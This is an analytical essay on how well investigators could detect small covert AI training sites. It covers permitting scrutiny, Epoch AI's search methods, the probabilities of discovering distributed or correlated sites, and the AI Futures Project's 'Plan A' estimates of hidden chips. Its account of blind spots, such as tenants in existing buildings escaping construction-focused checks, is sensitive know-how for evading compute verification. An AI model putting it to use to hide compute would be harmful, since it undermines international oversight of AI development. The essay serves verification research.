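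In all of these places, local scrutiny centers on new buildings. It would probably catch a new 5 MW data center in Loudoun County, where the developer would have to explain the project at two public hearings. In a Texas county without zoning powers, the same building might never come before a planning board. A hub can therefore be the riskier place to hide new construction. But a tenant who moves into a finished building or already leases space in one triggers none of these procedures.

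### An accidental discovery in Ohio

Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance near Meta's in New Albany, Ohio, a rare example of one data center leading researchers to others. This supports the view that a hub attracts more scrutiny, but only for buildings recognizable from above. The same researchers could have seen a colocation building with a 5 MW training tenant and correctly recorded it as a colocation building without learning about the tenant. They were also compiling a list of large AI data centers, so even a separate 5 MW building might not have interested them.

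By contrast, the Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, were isolated, which made them easy for the team to pick out once it knew which county to search. Without the news report that named the county, the team would have had no reason to look there.

Such leads may become easier to find in remote places. When images don't reveal a data center's location, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search permits and other documents for an address. These tools make it much easier to read the records of hundreds of rural counties, which few journalists would do by hand. The method depends on local governments putting their permits online, and many do not. Epoch AI also accepts that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumor or database.

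### One site or twenty

A developer who spread a training run over several small sites instead of one building would give investigators several chances to find it. The whistleblower formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, applies here if *p* is each site's chance of discovery within a year, *n* is the number of sites and the discoveries are independent. With *p* at 5 percent and 20 sites, the chance of finding at least one within a year is 64 percent. At the same rate of discovery, the chance during a 39-day run is only about 10 percent. But the sites would have to exist for some time before and after the run, which gives investigators longer to find them.

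Independence is a strong assumption, because twenty sites might rent from the same landlord, buy from the same server dealer or use the same technicians, and a single clue could then expose many of them. The table keeps each site's risk at 5 percent a year and varies only how many sites the same clue could expose.

| What the 20 sites share | Chance of finding at least one in a year | Average number found in a year with a discovery |
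|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 1.6 |
| Four landlords, with five sites each | 19% | 5.4 |
| One supplier for all 20 | 5% | 20 |

Every row averages one site found per year, but shared landlords and suppliers make discoveries rarer and each one exposes more sites. A supplier that equips 20 sites probably attracts more attention than one that equips a single site, so the 5 percent in the last row may be too low. Investigators benefit after the first discovery, when the supplier's records could lead them to the other 19. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centers need many specialized components besides AI chips, so a dealer in cooling equipment or power supplies might also have a useful customer list.

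A single flaw in the search can also affect every site. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the investigators' methods work on sites of this size, giving them a 10 percent chance of finding each site in a year, and a 50 percent chance that the methods don't work at all. The average is still 5 percent per site, but the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls from 64 to 44 percent, because having more sites doesn't make detection more likely if the methods don't work.

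The same caution applies to combining methods. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that using independent methods together raises the chance of detection. Three independent methods that each find 30 percent of sites would together find 66 percent. But satellite images, building permits and neighbors' complaints all work best when there is new construction, so all three are likely to miss a tenant in an existing hall. A verifier who treated them as independent would be far too confident of finding that tenant.

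### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most ambitious recent attempt to estimate how much computing a government could hide is in one of the supplements to "AI 2040: Plan A", which deals with covert projects. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published Plan A in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to control AI development together, and both move their AI chips to licensed data centers that the other side can audit.

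Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, summarizes the supplement's conclusions in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group expects the two governments to find most chips easily, because they are in enormous data centers, and to trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. It estimates that the governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The plan's worst-case assumption is that a government has hidden the other 1.5 percent and is using them to build a dangerous military AI. The group calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

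The plan can therefore tolerate a good deal of undetected computing. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million leading AI chips, and 1.5 percent of them is about 303,000, enough for 177 sites like the 5 MW example. One such site has less than 0.01 percent of the total. The plan's safety does not depend on finding a site that small, and the estimate is not evidence that anyone could find one.

The group estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It also says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing and that substantial uncertainty remains.

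Readers of the scenario disagreed about detection as well. One commenter, discussing a more drastic plan in which governments dismantle the chip industry, thought it more than 70 percent likely that spies would uncover a covert project and doubted that anyone would attempt one with 100,000 hidden chips. That figure is a personal judgment about a whole national program, and it is compatible with a low chance of finding any particular site. If the program had 58 sites of 5 MW each, and finding any one of them were enough to expose it, a 2 percent chance of finding each site would give about a 70 percent chance of exposing the program.
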